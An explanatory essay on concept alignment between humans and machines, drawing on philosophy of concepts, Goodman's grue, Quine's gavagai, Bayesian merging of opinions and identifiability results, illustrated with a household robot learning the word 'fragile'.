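# Designing machines to communicate with humans when their concepts may differ

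## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share a concept?

People increasingly use ordinary language to ask machines questions or tell them what to do. This works only to the extent that the person and the machine apply the words to the same things. Concept alignment means that a person's concepts and a machine's agree well enough for the task at hand, including on cases that neither has encountered before. The subject draws on philosophy, cognitive psychology and machine learning, which use its basic terms differently, so it helps to define them first.

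A concept, in the broad sense, is whatever a mind or machine uses to treat different things as the same kind for prediction, action or speech. Someone with the concept of a chair will sit on a model she has never seen. A symbol is the mark or sound that stands for a concept. Hu (2025) points out in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that English and Chinese have different symbols for the same concept of a horse, so a one-line dictionary entry is usually enough to translate the word. The extension of a concept is the set of all cases, seen and unseen, to which it applies. The extension of "avocado" is every avocado, yet a few examples are normally enough for a newcomer to learn a usable boundary between avocados and other things. How many examples or how much description newcomers need depends on what they already know, and people who have never encountered a horse need a long description.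 Boundaries can also change, as that of "planet" did when astronomers excluded Pluto.

A representation is the internal state a system uses to encode an input. A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face turns the camera image into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list. Both lists are representations. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations a system uses to describe the world. A driver's map has roads and speed limits but no benches, so it cannot help someone find a place to sit. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its evidence equally well. A child who hears the animal next door called "dog" applies the word to other dogs rather than to everything that lives next door.

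### A robot learns "fragile"

Suppose a household robot has to learn the word "fragile" from its owner. The robot's ontology contains four yes/no features: glass, thin, hollow and heavy. The house holds sixteen objects, one for each combination of these features. The owner in effect counts only the thin objects as fragile. She labels four objects for the robot and leaves the other twelve for later. Three of those twelve appear at the bottom of the table.

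| Object | Glass | Thin | Hollow | Heavy | Owner's view | Shown to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | yes | yes | yes | no | fragile | yes |
| Mirror | yes | yes | no | yes | fragile | yes |
| Iron casserole | no | no | yes | yes | not fragile | yes |
| Solid rubber ball | no | no | no | no | not fragile | yes |
| Porcelain cup | no | yes | yes | no | fragile | no |
| Glass paperweight | yes | no | no | yes | not fragile | no |
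| Thick plastic tub | no | no | yes | no | not fragile | no |

An owner and a robot can agree on a concept at four levels: they can use the same word, classify known examples the same way, classify new cases the same way, and relate the concept to other concepts in the same way. They can agree at one level without agreeing at the next.

A robot might learn the word "fragile" from parcel labels and apply it to anything light. It would use the same word as its owner but get two of her four examples wrong, calling the light ball fragile and the heavy mirror not fragile.

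A robot with the rule "glass things are fragile" sorts all four of the owner's examples correctly, but disagrees with her on eight of the twelve unseen objects. For instance, it stacks the casserole on the porcelain cup and wraps the paperweight in tissue. The four examples fit both "glass" and "thin", so they cannot show which rule she means. This is called underdetermination. The examples also fit "hollow or heavy but not both". If the robot never considers that rule, it is because of its inductive bias, not its evidence.

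A robot with the rule "thin" sorts every object in the house as the owner does. But her concept of "fragile" also connects to other things she knows, such as that fragile things break when dropped and that padding makes this less likely. If the robot's concept connects only to "kept on the top shelf", the robot cannot work out that a cup wrapped in a towel can be carried under a book. This difference starts to matter as soon as the owner brings home a seventeenth object, such as a laptop, that the four features describe badly.

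The grades do not always build on one another, though. Speakers of English and Chinese can share everything about horses except the word. A system can also relate a concept to others correctly, at least in what it says, while sorting examples badly. For *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models (programs that learn from text to predict what comes next) to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged whether an example fell under the concept in a little over a quarter of cases, and they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. Newer models have since replaced all seven, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates describe older systems.

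The argument that Mancoridis and colleagues built around the experiment has held up better than the experiment itself. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each possible definition or example a 1 (valid) or a 0 (not valid), with *f*\* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables, for example, will get all haikus wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only a small "keystone" set of questions, chosen so that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. The same inference works for machines if their possible misunderstandings are the same as people's, but we have no reason to assume that they are. A correct definition of "fragile" is therefore much weaker evidence that a new robot understands the word than that a new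 housemate does.

### What a concept might be

What counts as sharing a concept depends on what a concept is, and philosophers and psychologists have several accounts. In the oldest, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under the concept, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains. A standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. Two parties share a concept when they have the same conditions, so an owner and a robot share "fragile" if both define it as "thin". But few concepts have agreed definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge since Edmund Gettier challenged "justified true belief" in 1963. Definitions also don't explain why people are quicker to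 call an apple a fruit than to call a plum one.

Prototype theory explains the apple by loosening the conditions. It treats a concept as a list of typical properties, and a member needs enough of them. Suppose the typical fragile thing is glass, thin, hollow and light, and anything with at least two of these properties counts as fragile. This rule fits all the owner's examples and includes the porcelain cup, which has three of the properties. It also includes the plastic tub, which she wouldn't mind dropping. On this account, a person and a machine can share a concept to a greater or lesser degree, because their lists, the weights on each property and the threshold can all be more or less alike. The account works best for quick judgements. It has more trouble explaining why most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

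In an exemplar account, the learner stores remembered cases instead of a summary and groups a new object with the case it most resembles. The paperweight differs from the mirror in one feature and from the other three examples in two or more, so a robot that works this way will call it fragile, contrary to both the owner's judgment and the result of the prototype rule. Sharing a concept then means having stored similar cases and judging resemblance in the same way, which people with different histories will do only roughly.

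The raccoon example suggests that people also consult something like a theory. *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the view that a concept's connections with a theory make it the concept it is. "Fragile" might get its content from beliefs about brittle materials, force and breaking. On this view, two parties share the concept if it plays the same role in the same theory for both. This standard comes closest to the most demanding grade of agreement, and it may be too strict. No two people hold exactly the same beliefs, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there may be no principled basis for saying that two people ever have the same concept, or that one person keeps the same one from year to year.

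Peter Gärdenfors's geometric account, published in 2000, treats a concept as a region in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) notes that this fits neural networks naturally, because their lists of numbers are already points in a space. On this account, sharing a concept requires the same space as well as the same region. The same examples from the owner can produce different regions if features are weighted differently. Suppose an object counts as fragile when it is nearer to a known fragile object than to any known sturdy one. If all features count equally, the porcelain cup is one step from the wine glass and counts as fragile. If a difference in "glass" counts as three steps, the cup is three steps from the wine glass but only two from the sturdy casserole and ball, so it does not count as fragile.

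These differences also appear in real data. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) turned nine mathematical accounts of concepts into sorting procedures, ran them on the same items and compared the results with people's categories. One procedure treated a category as a region, another as a set of necessary and jointly sufficient features. "Crowbar", which people put with carpenter's tools, ended up in seven different categories. Four procedures placed it among the birds, but they all made this mistake for the same reason. They started from the same numerical representations of words, in which "crowbar" was close to "crow" (a similarity of 0.735, against at most 0.32 for any other tool). Shani warns against reading the overall scores as a ranking, because three of the nine procedures had learned from the human category labels.

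Many philosophers now suspect that no single account of concepts is enough, and that people use prototypes to sort things quickly and theories to make considered judgements. If so, a machine could share a person's concept for one purpose but not another.

### Do machines have concepts at all?

Some philosophers would object that the robot has no concept of "fragile" to compare. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* uses the example of lavender. A person can use the concept in abstract reasoning, and also connects it to how the plant looks, how it smells and how it feels to pick. A language model has never seen, smelled or picked anything, so on this view it lacks the sensory experience that human concepts connect to.

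Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised an older objection, about structure, in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry" (an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Symbols that recombine by rule explain why such abilities come together. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) stresses that the challenge was always to explain why a neural network would behave systematically, not to show that it can. Even a lookup table can behave systematically if someone fills in every line, but nothing about a table explains why no line is missing.

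On the other side, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models have working equivalents of concepts. Their main evidence is a "feature", a direction in a model's internal numbers, that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and at pictures of it, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", which shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour and doesn't just accompany the topic. The response to pictures also weakens the premise that such models process only text, though processing a photograph of a bridge is very different from walking across one. As for structure,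 *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models matched the way people learn logical rules better than symbolic models with logic built in did, but this is evidence about behaviour, which defenders of the 1988 challenge never disputed.

How much any of this proves depends on the standard used. On the view Millière and Buckner describe, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A number inside the robot that rises for thin objects meets the first condition, and it meets the second if changing it changes the robot's grip. Whether a high value for the paperweight is an error depends on what the number is for, which an experiment alone cannot settle. People also disagree about what determines meaning. Cappelen and Dever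 (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, work in the externalist tradition, which ties meaning to a speaker's connections with the world and community, so two very different systems could mean the same thing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that disagreements about machine understanding often come more from different criteria than from conflicting evidence.

In *Concepts* (2024), the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose book prompted Fisher's argument, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, which would exclude any machine that is not conscious. But in his reply to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that allows wider and narrower definitions, and recommends stating clearly which attributes one means and what they explain.

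This is enough to state the communication problem. The owner can observe which objects the robot calls fragile and check what it then infers and does about them. Even if a philosopher persuades her that the robot has no concepts, she still has the problem of a cup stacked under a casserole. The dispute over whether machines have concepts does help suggest where misunderstandings might occur. If Fisher is right, we would expect a machine to misuse words most where people rely on touch or smell. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues more generally that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

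### Concepts before values

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly concerned values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that a machine must first understand the world through the concepts people use. For example, a robot could share its owner's priorities exactly, including the top priority of keeping fragile things whole, and still break her cup because it takes "fragile" to mean "glass".

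Rane and colleagues give examples of concepts that differ between people. An Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian one both talk of "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality while the Newtonian is explaining the paths of projectiles, so they have no common standard for judging each other's claims. A young child who watches the same amount of juice go into a short glass and a tall one believes that the tall glass holds more, so a child and an adult who both want to divide the juice fairly may be unable to agree on how. Rane and colleagues also cite an image classifier for which "wolf" meant the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of people crossing outside a crosswalk.

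*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how the error also arises in reverse, when an observer infers values from behaviour. An observer who sees someone standing in a bike lane, and assumes he knows what a bike lane is, would naturally conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him. People in the paper's experiment on inferring goals allowed for such gaps in awareness.

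Rane and colleagues argue that conversation with machines should work as well as conversation among people. This does not require identical concepts, since two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a red apple and the other of a green one. But the researchers want stricter proof of shared concepts from a machine than from a person, because a machine lacks the body and experience that let people take so much about one another for granted. They also doubt that training a system on human rankings of its outputs is enough, since nobody knows how much this changes its concepts as well as its behaviour.

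The claim that concepts come first seems right about dependence, because the robot carries out any instruction about fragile things through its own concept of them. Shared concepts are not sufficient, since two adults who agree about volume can still quarrel over the juice. The claim is weaker when it concerns the order of work. Where the owner draws the line around "fragile" depends partly on which breakages she minds, so the robot can hardly learn the concept without learning some of her values. The method in the 2023 paper infers a person's concepts and goals together. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends the priority of concepts only as a matter of operational order, and grants that training on human preferences works where people and machine already describe the situation in compatible terms.

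## Why can the same evidence lead to different concepts?

After the owner's first four labels, the robot could not tell whether "fragile" means "glass" or "thin", and more labels may not help. Suppose she labels four more of the sixteen objects in her house, marking a microscope slide and a glass aquarium as fragile, and the plastic tub and an iron dumbbell as not fragile. Each of the eight objects she has now labeled is either both glass and thin or neither, so the rules "glass" and "thin" both sort all of them correctly. The two rules still give different answers for the other eight objects, including the porcelain cup and the paperweight.

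Many other rules fit too. For this robot, a concept is a yes or no for each of sixteen objects, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Each label halves the number that still fit, so four labels leave 4,096 and eight leave 256. The new labels rule out "hollow or heavy but not both", for example, because the slide is fragile but neither hollow nor heavy. But the porcelain cup is fragile under 128 of the 256 remaining concepts and not fragile under the other 128, and the same goes for any other unlabelled object. If the robot gave every concept equal weight, it could infer nothing about a ninth object from eight labels. It can generalise only because its inductive bias favours some concepts before it sees any labels.

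*Magical Categories*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts the possible concepts for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such images, and a concept can include or exclude each one, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner without inductive bias would need a label for every image to identify the right one. Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build the values of more intelligent machines on the result. Labelled photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit a concept of "smile" that includes microscopic smiley faces as well as one that excludes them. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would easily tell the difference. Yudkowsky answers that a machine could tell the two kinds of image apart and still not know whether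 a person wants both counted as smiles. The machine classifies new cases according to how it generalises, but the right classification depends on what the person cares about, which may involve questions that nobody had faced when the examples were collected. For instance, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder.

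The count proves that labels alone cannot determine a concept. A machine may still pick a good one, because every working learner has a bias toward some concepts over others. The same count applies to a child learning "dog", who manages with a few examples. A machine is more likely to pick the concept a person means if its bias resembles the person's.

### Bayes' rule and the eight labels

Suppose a visitor and the robot learn the owner's word from the same eight labels, and both consider only two rules, "glass" and "thin". The visitor starts out thinking "glass" is four times as likely as "thin", and the robot thinks the reverse, so their odds for "glass" are 4:1 and 1:4. By Bayes' rule, a learner's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if "glass" is right divided by its probability if "thin" is right. Both rules predict each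 of the eight labels equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The visitor still gives "glass" a probability of 80%, and the robot still gives it 20%.

This would remain true if the owner sometimes made mistakes. If she mislabels one object in ten, each of her eight labels has a probability of 0.9 under either rule, so the ratio is still 1. Showing the same objects again, however many times, would not change it. Only a label for one of the other eight objects can change the odds, as the table shows for an owner with that error rate.

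| Evidence so far | Ratio for the new evidence (glass : thin) | Visitor's odds | Visitor's belief in "glass" | Robot's odds | Robot's belief in "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4:1 | 80% | 1:4 | 20% |
| The eight labels | 1:1 | 4:1 | 80% | 1:4 | 20% |
| Porcelain cup: fragile | 1:9 | 4:9 | 31% | 1:36 | 3% |
| Paperweight: not fragile | 1:9 | 4:81 | 5% | 1:324 | 0.3% |

The owner means "thin", so in this case the human learner favoured the wrong concept. Neither learner reasoned badly. They couldn't have worked out from the eight labels which of them was right, but either could have asked about the cup.

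### Grue

The robot might break the tie by choosing the simplest rule. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the classic argument that this settles very little. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. The same observations therefore also fit "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

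Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial mixture of colour and time only because we start with "green" and "blue". He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for blue things examined before *t* and green things not examined before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

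The robot's problem has the same form. Suppose it has one sensor for "glass" and another for "matched", which switches on when an object is both glass and thin, or neither. The robot must then define "thin" as "glass if matched, and otherwise not glass", which looks as contrived as "grue". If its sensors were for "thin" and "matched", the definition of "glass" would look just as contrived. So a preference for simple rules does not make two learners agree unless they start with similar basic terms.

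Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green" to make successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" wins when the two conflict. This describes what people do fairly well, but it doesn't explain why they started with "green" or why their habits should be a good guide to emeralds they have not seen. It also gives learners with different histories no reason to agree. For example, "glass" would be entrenched for a robot that spent its first year sorting recycling, while "thin" would be entrenched for an owner who has broken a lot of china.

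The philosopher W. V. Quine explained generalisation by a sense of similarity that is older than language. People generalise across things that resemble one another, and green things resemble one another more than grue things do. In a passage quoted in *Natural kind*, Quine argues that some standard of similarity must be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike to it, it could never form a habit. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says the innate standard works because natural selection presumably favoured a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature.

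This explains why people agree with one another better than it explains why a machine should agree with them, since a machine has no such ancestry. People's standards of similarity also vary. Quine adds that a person's sense of similarity changes with age, that the person comes to have more than one, and that science eventually replaces these with standards based on theory. A child may group whales with fish while a biologist groups them with cows, so a machine that had to learn "similar" from people would learn something different from each.

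### Gavagai

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, described a disagreement that might never be discovered, unlike one about "grue", which somebody can discover by examining the right emerald. A linguist is translating an unknown language. When a rabbit is in view, a speaker of the language answers yes when asked "Gavagai?", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker would answer yes on exactly the same occasions if the word applied to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit. Pointing cannot settle which meaning is right, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one and to a stage of one.

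Before the linguist can ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, or how many gavagais there are, she must work out which expressions mean "same" and "how many", using the same kind of evidence. She can still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part" if she translates the supposed word for "is the same as" as "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine concludes that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker is enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts or stages.

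Critics have looked for sentences that would distinguish between such translations. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, cites Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among the philosophers who offered counterexamples. One test is to combine "gavagai" with the speaker's word for "white". A brown rabbit with white feet has white parts, so if "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the speaker ought to agree that a white gavagai is present. If she does not, "rabbit" seems the better translation. A defender of Quine can keep "rabbit part" by translating the word for "white" as "part of a white animal". This makes the translation more awkward, so the linguist again needs a reason to prefer simple translations.

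Developmental psychologists such as Ellen Markman have proposed that biases help children learn their first language. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to a whole object rather than a part, that it extends to other things of the same kind, and that each object has only one name. These biases explain why a child who hears "rabbit" seldom takes it to mean "ear". The proposal leaves open where the biases come from, and how children get past them to learn that one animal can be a rabbit, a pet and a nuisance. It also doesn't settle Quine's doubt that there is a fact about which translation is right. The biases matter to designers mainly because a machine may not share them. A robot might apply "fragile" to parts as well as whole objects. It could agree with its owner about which trays have something fragile on them, but disagree about how many fragile things there are because it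 counts the cup's handle separately.

Quine also noticed that examples teach some words much better than others. People looking at the same thing nearly always agree on whether it is red, but whether they agree that a man is a bachelor depends on what they already know about him. A linguist who collected the faces that prompted people to say "bachelor" would find no common feature to help her predict which face would prompt it next. Speakers use such a word consistently because they link it to other words, in this case "unmarried man".

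### When does more evidence bring agreement?

Learners who start with very different beliefs often converge when they see the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that they must converge under one condition, and QuantEcon's economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem. Two observers watch the same endless sequence of events and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After *n* observations, each assigns a probability to every event that could happen in the rest of the sequence. Let *d*ₙ be the largest gap between their probabilities for any such event. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one is certain of something the other considers impossible.

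The condition is absolute continuity, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain as agreement about which events are possible. The observers may give an event very different probabilities, but neither may give zero probability to an event the other thinks possible. If they meet this condition, both observers assign probability 1 to *d*ₙ shrinking to zero. If the first observer gives nonzero probability to every event the second thinks possible, but not the reverse, this result is guaranteed only under the second observer's probabilities.

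QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin. A sceptic initially gives heads a probability of about 0.11, and an optimist gives it about 0.89. In a simulation where the coin lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart after 600 flips. Agreement about the whole future takes longer, with *d*ₙ falling from 0.99 to 0.23 over the same flips. (Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is fixed at exactly 0.65, because both observers spread their beliefs over a continuous range and so gave that exact value zero probability. A different theorem guarantees the convergence here.) The condition on the priors is essential. If one observer is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 70%, *d*ₙ stays at 1 however long they watch.

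The theorem covers only events in the sequence that both observers see. Suppose the sequence consists of the owner's eight labelled objects, shown repeatedly. The visitor and the robot expect the same labels, so *d*ₙ is zero from the start. They still disagree about all eight of the other objects, including the porcelain cup, because the labels of those objects are not events in the sequence. If objects like the cup appear regularly, the theorem applies to them too, and the disagreement disappears as the table shows. A disagreement between someone who favours "green" and someone who favours "grue" would also end, provided that neither is certain, but not until *t*, since the theorem doesn't limit how long agreement takes. Agreeing or refusing to say "gavagai", however many times, would not separate "rabbit" from "rabbit part".

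Quine gives an example of how such a disagreement can stay hidden. American nickels once had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so a novice and an expert would both believe that every "Indian nickel" was a "buffalo nickel". If they saw a coin with the Indian's head but a different design on the back, the novice might conclude that there were two kinds of Indian nickel, and the expert that the coin was a fake. If they saw only genuine nickels, they could go years without discovering this difference.

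### Learning without labels

Machine-learning systems often learn from unlabelled data and must work out which properties vary. For example, a set of photographs might show vases that differ only in height and in the darkness of the glaze, which vary independently. Researchers write this as *X* = *f*(*Z*), where *Z* is the list of hidden factors (height and darkness), *f* is the process that turns them into a picture and *X* is the picture. The learner sees only *X* and has to recover *Z* and *f*. The model is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from specified differences such as the order of the factors. Wu (2026) explains in *Beyond ICA* that this definition assumes the learner knows the exact distribution of the data, so collecting more pictures cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

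When *f* is linear, a method called independent component analysis (ICA) can usually recover the factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) mentions the standard example of a cocktail party, where the method separates recordings of several people talking at once into individual voices, up to their order and volume. It fails when more than one factor follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose height *h* and darkness *d* are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new factors:

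*u* = (*h* + *d*)/√2 and *v* = (*h* − *d*)/√2

Like height and darkness, *u* and *v* are independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that starts from *u* and *v*, converts them back to height and darkness, and then draws the vase will produce the same pictures, equally often, as a model that starts from height and darkness. A person sorts the vases into tall and short, or dark and pale. A machine that uses *u* and *v* would put tall dark vases at one end of one scale and tall pale vases at one end of the other, and the photographs would give no evidence against sorting them this way.

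When *f* can be nonlinear, the problem also arises for factors that don't follow a bell curve, because a learner can stretch each factor until it does, mix the factors as above and then undo the stretching. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) credits the impossibility result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and to Francesco Locatello and others. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can learn the separate factors from unlabelled data without inductive biases on both the model and the data. In their experiments, it also seemed impossible to identify which models separated the factors well without some supervision.

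Further assumptions can make it possible to recover the factors. One approach uses extra information about where each example came from, such as which workshop made each vase. In a workshop where height varies more than darkness, *u* and *v* are correlated, which rules them out as independent factors. According to Wu, the best-known methods of this type need more than 2*d* groups when there are *d* Gaussian factors, so the vases would have to come from at least five workshops. Other methods use several views of the same object, an idea related to natural latents, or assume that each factor affects only a few parts of the picture. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restricts *f* in another way, by assuming that small changes in different factors alter the picture in perpendicular directions. It shows that this assumption, together with independence, is enough to recover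 each factor separately.

Wu's own result needs no labels. It assumes that the hidden factors form several Gaussian clusters and that *f* is made of flat pieces, as in many neural networks. The main condition on the clusters is that no affine change of coordinates (a linear change plus a shift) maps the set of clusters onto itself, and two clusters are generally enough to satisfy it. With some further conditions on how the pieces of *f* meet, the data determine the factors up to an affine change. The switch from height and darkness to *u* and *v* is itself an affine change, so this result does not rule it out. To recover height and darkness themselves, Wu must also assume that they are independent within each cluster. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* gives a similar guarantee, also up to an affine change, for a method of extracting what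 two views have in common.

These results replace an unstated bias with an explicit assumption, which is useful only if the assumption is true of the data. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* argues that the standard models are wrong whenever the data have a more complicated shape. For instance, a vase on a turntable returns to its first view after a full turn, so its angle belongs on a circle rather than a line. Even a method that perfectly recovered the factors that produced the pictures would miss some concepts people use, such as whether a vase would suit a buyer's kitchen.

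### What can text alone settle?

Language models learn largely from text, so it matters whether text can fix what words mean. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) proves a narrower limit than its title suggests, on how often a listener can recover what a speaker means on a particular occasion from the words alone. Suppose a robot's owner says "put that away" when four objects are on the table, and each is equally likely to be the one she means. If the robot has only her words, it will be right at most a quarter of the time.

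The general bound is

*p* ≤ 1 − (H(*M* | *U*) − H₂(*p*)) / log(|*M*| − 1)

where *p* is the probability that the listener is right, H(*M* | *U*) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance, H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right, and |*M*| is the number of possible meanings. With four equally likely objects, H(*M* | *U*) is 2 bits. Setting *p* to 0.25 makes H₂(*p*) about 0.81 bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the right-hand side also comes to 0.25. Cheng and Cotterell split H(*M* | *U*) into the uncertainty that would remain even if the listener knew the context and the part that context would remove. In this example, seeing where the owner is pointing would remove all of it.

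The bound was tested on more than 900,000 short Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which left out a pronoun that the listener had to infer. The calculated upper bound for identifying the pronoun was about 94%. A simple rule that used the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and classifiers trained on the internal states of six models did not do much better. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, but the bound applies to models of any size.

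The theorem applies equally to a person who reads a subtitle without seeing the programme, so it isn't evidence that human and machine concepts differ. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a language model in ordinary use can read. The theorem concerns what a speaker means now, not how a word applies to new cases. A robot with the owner's exact concept of "fragile" would still have to guess which object she meant by "that". If it saw her point, it could pick up the right cup, but with a different concept of "fragile" it might then stack a casserole on it.

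Cheng and Cotterell discuss two earlier results that bear more closely on concepts. In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences, and is never told which sentences are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of finding the right grammar. An owner who showed the robot only fragile things would create a similar problem, because "everything is fragile" would fit all her examples. In 2021 Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text cannot determine whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Their proof covers a class of languages in which meaning depends on context, and does not establish how much of an English word's meaning a model can learn from text.

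## What shapes human concepts, and what shapes a machine's?

The inductive biases that let people generalize from a few examples come largely from the conditions of human life. A machine's biases come from its training data, objective (the score it is trained to improve), architecture, senses and scale, most of which its designers choose.

### Three limits on human minds

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many features of human thought to three limits: people have little time to learn, only one brain to think with, and no way to copy what they know into someone else's head.

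A person has less than a million hours in which to learn everything, and must learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from a few examples to survive. By contrast, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person would need over 5,000 years of continuous talking to say that much. A learner with little data needs a strong inductive bias, so human concepts tend to be learnable from a few examples. Like Quine, Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied much of this bias. Designers can imitate evolution with meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting point across many small tasks until it can learn each of them from a few examples.

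Concepts are also more useful when data is scarce. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, consider a farmer who can run only one trial to learn the effects of two fertilisers. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can apply them together and learn about both at once. Suppose the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, and the random variation in his harvest is as large as his initial uncertainty about each fertiliser. Davies and Sankar's formula then implies that the best trial removes 58% of his uncertainty, measured as variance, compared with 25% if he thinks the effects are unrelated. With unlimited trials, the concept of nitrogen would no longer help him, because he could measure each effect directly. A machine with enough data may likewise do a task well without forming the concept a person would use for it.

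Limited computation makes people break problems into parts and ignore details. Computers have established that a Rubik's cube never needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and that have intermediate goals, such as completing one side. "A completed side" is a useful concept only to a solver who can't plan all the way to the end. Griffiths describes this as a choice about how to think. A person should choose the computation *c* with the highest value of

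(expected benefit of the best action found by *c*) − cost(*c*)

A person packing cups does better with a rough idea of "fragile" than by working out the stress on every handle.

The third limit explains why people need language and teaching. A robot that has learned "fragile" can copy its entire internal state to a second robot, but the robot's owner has to explain the word to a visitor. Human concepts must therefore be ones people can pass on through words, gestures and examples.

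Griffiths offers an explanation of known facts rather than a new experiment, and notes that all vertebrates share these limits, so the limits alone can't explain what is special about human concepts. Machines sometimes face these limits too. A household robot may have been trained on far more text than its owner will ever read, but it has only a few labels from her to learn what she means by "fragile", so it is as short of data as a person would be.

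### How languages divide up colours

The information bottleneck gives a mathematical account of how limited communication could shape word meanings. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, applied it to colour. A speaker has a colour in mind, but her perception is imprecise, so her meaning *M* is a spread of probabilities over similar colours. She chooses a word *W*, and a listener uses the word to work out the actual colour *Y*. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

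F = I(*M*; *W*) − β I(*W*; *Y*)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour. β sets the weight given to accuracy. If β is 1 or less, no vocabulary is better than one word for everything. As β grows without limit, every colour gets its own word.

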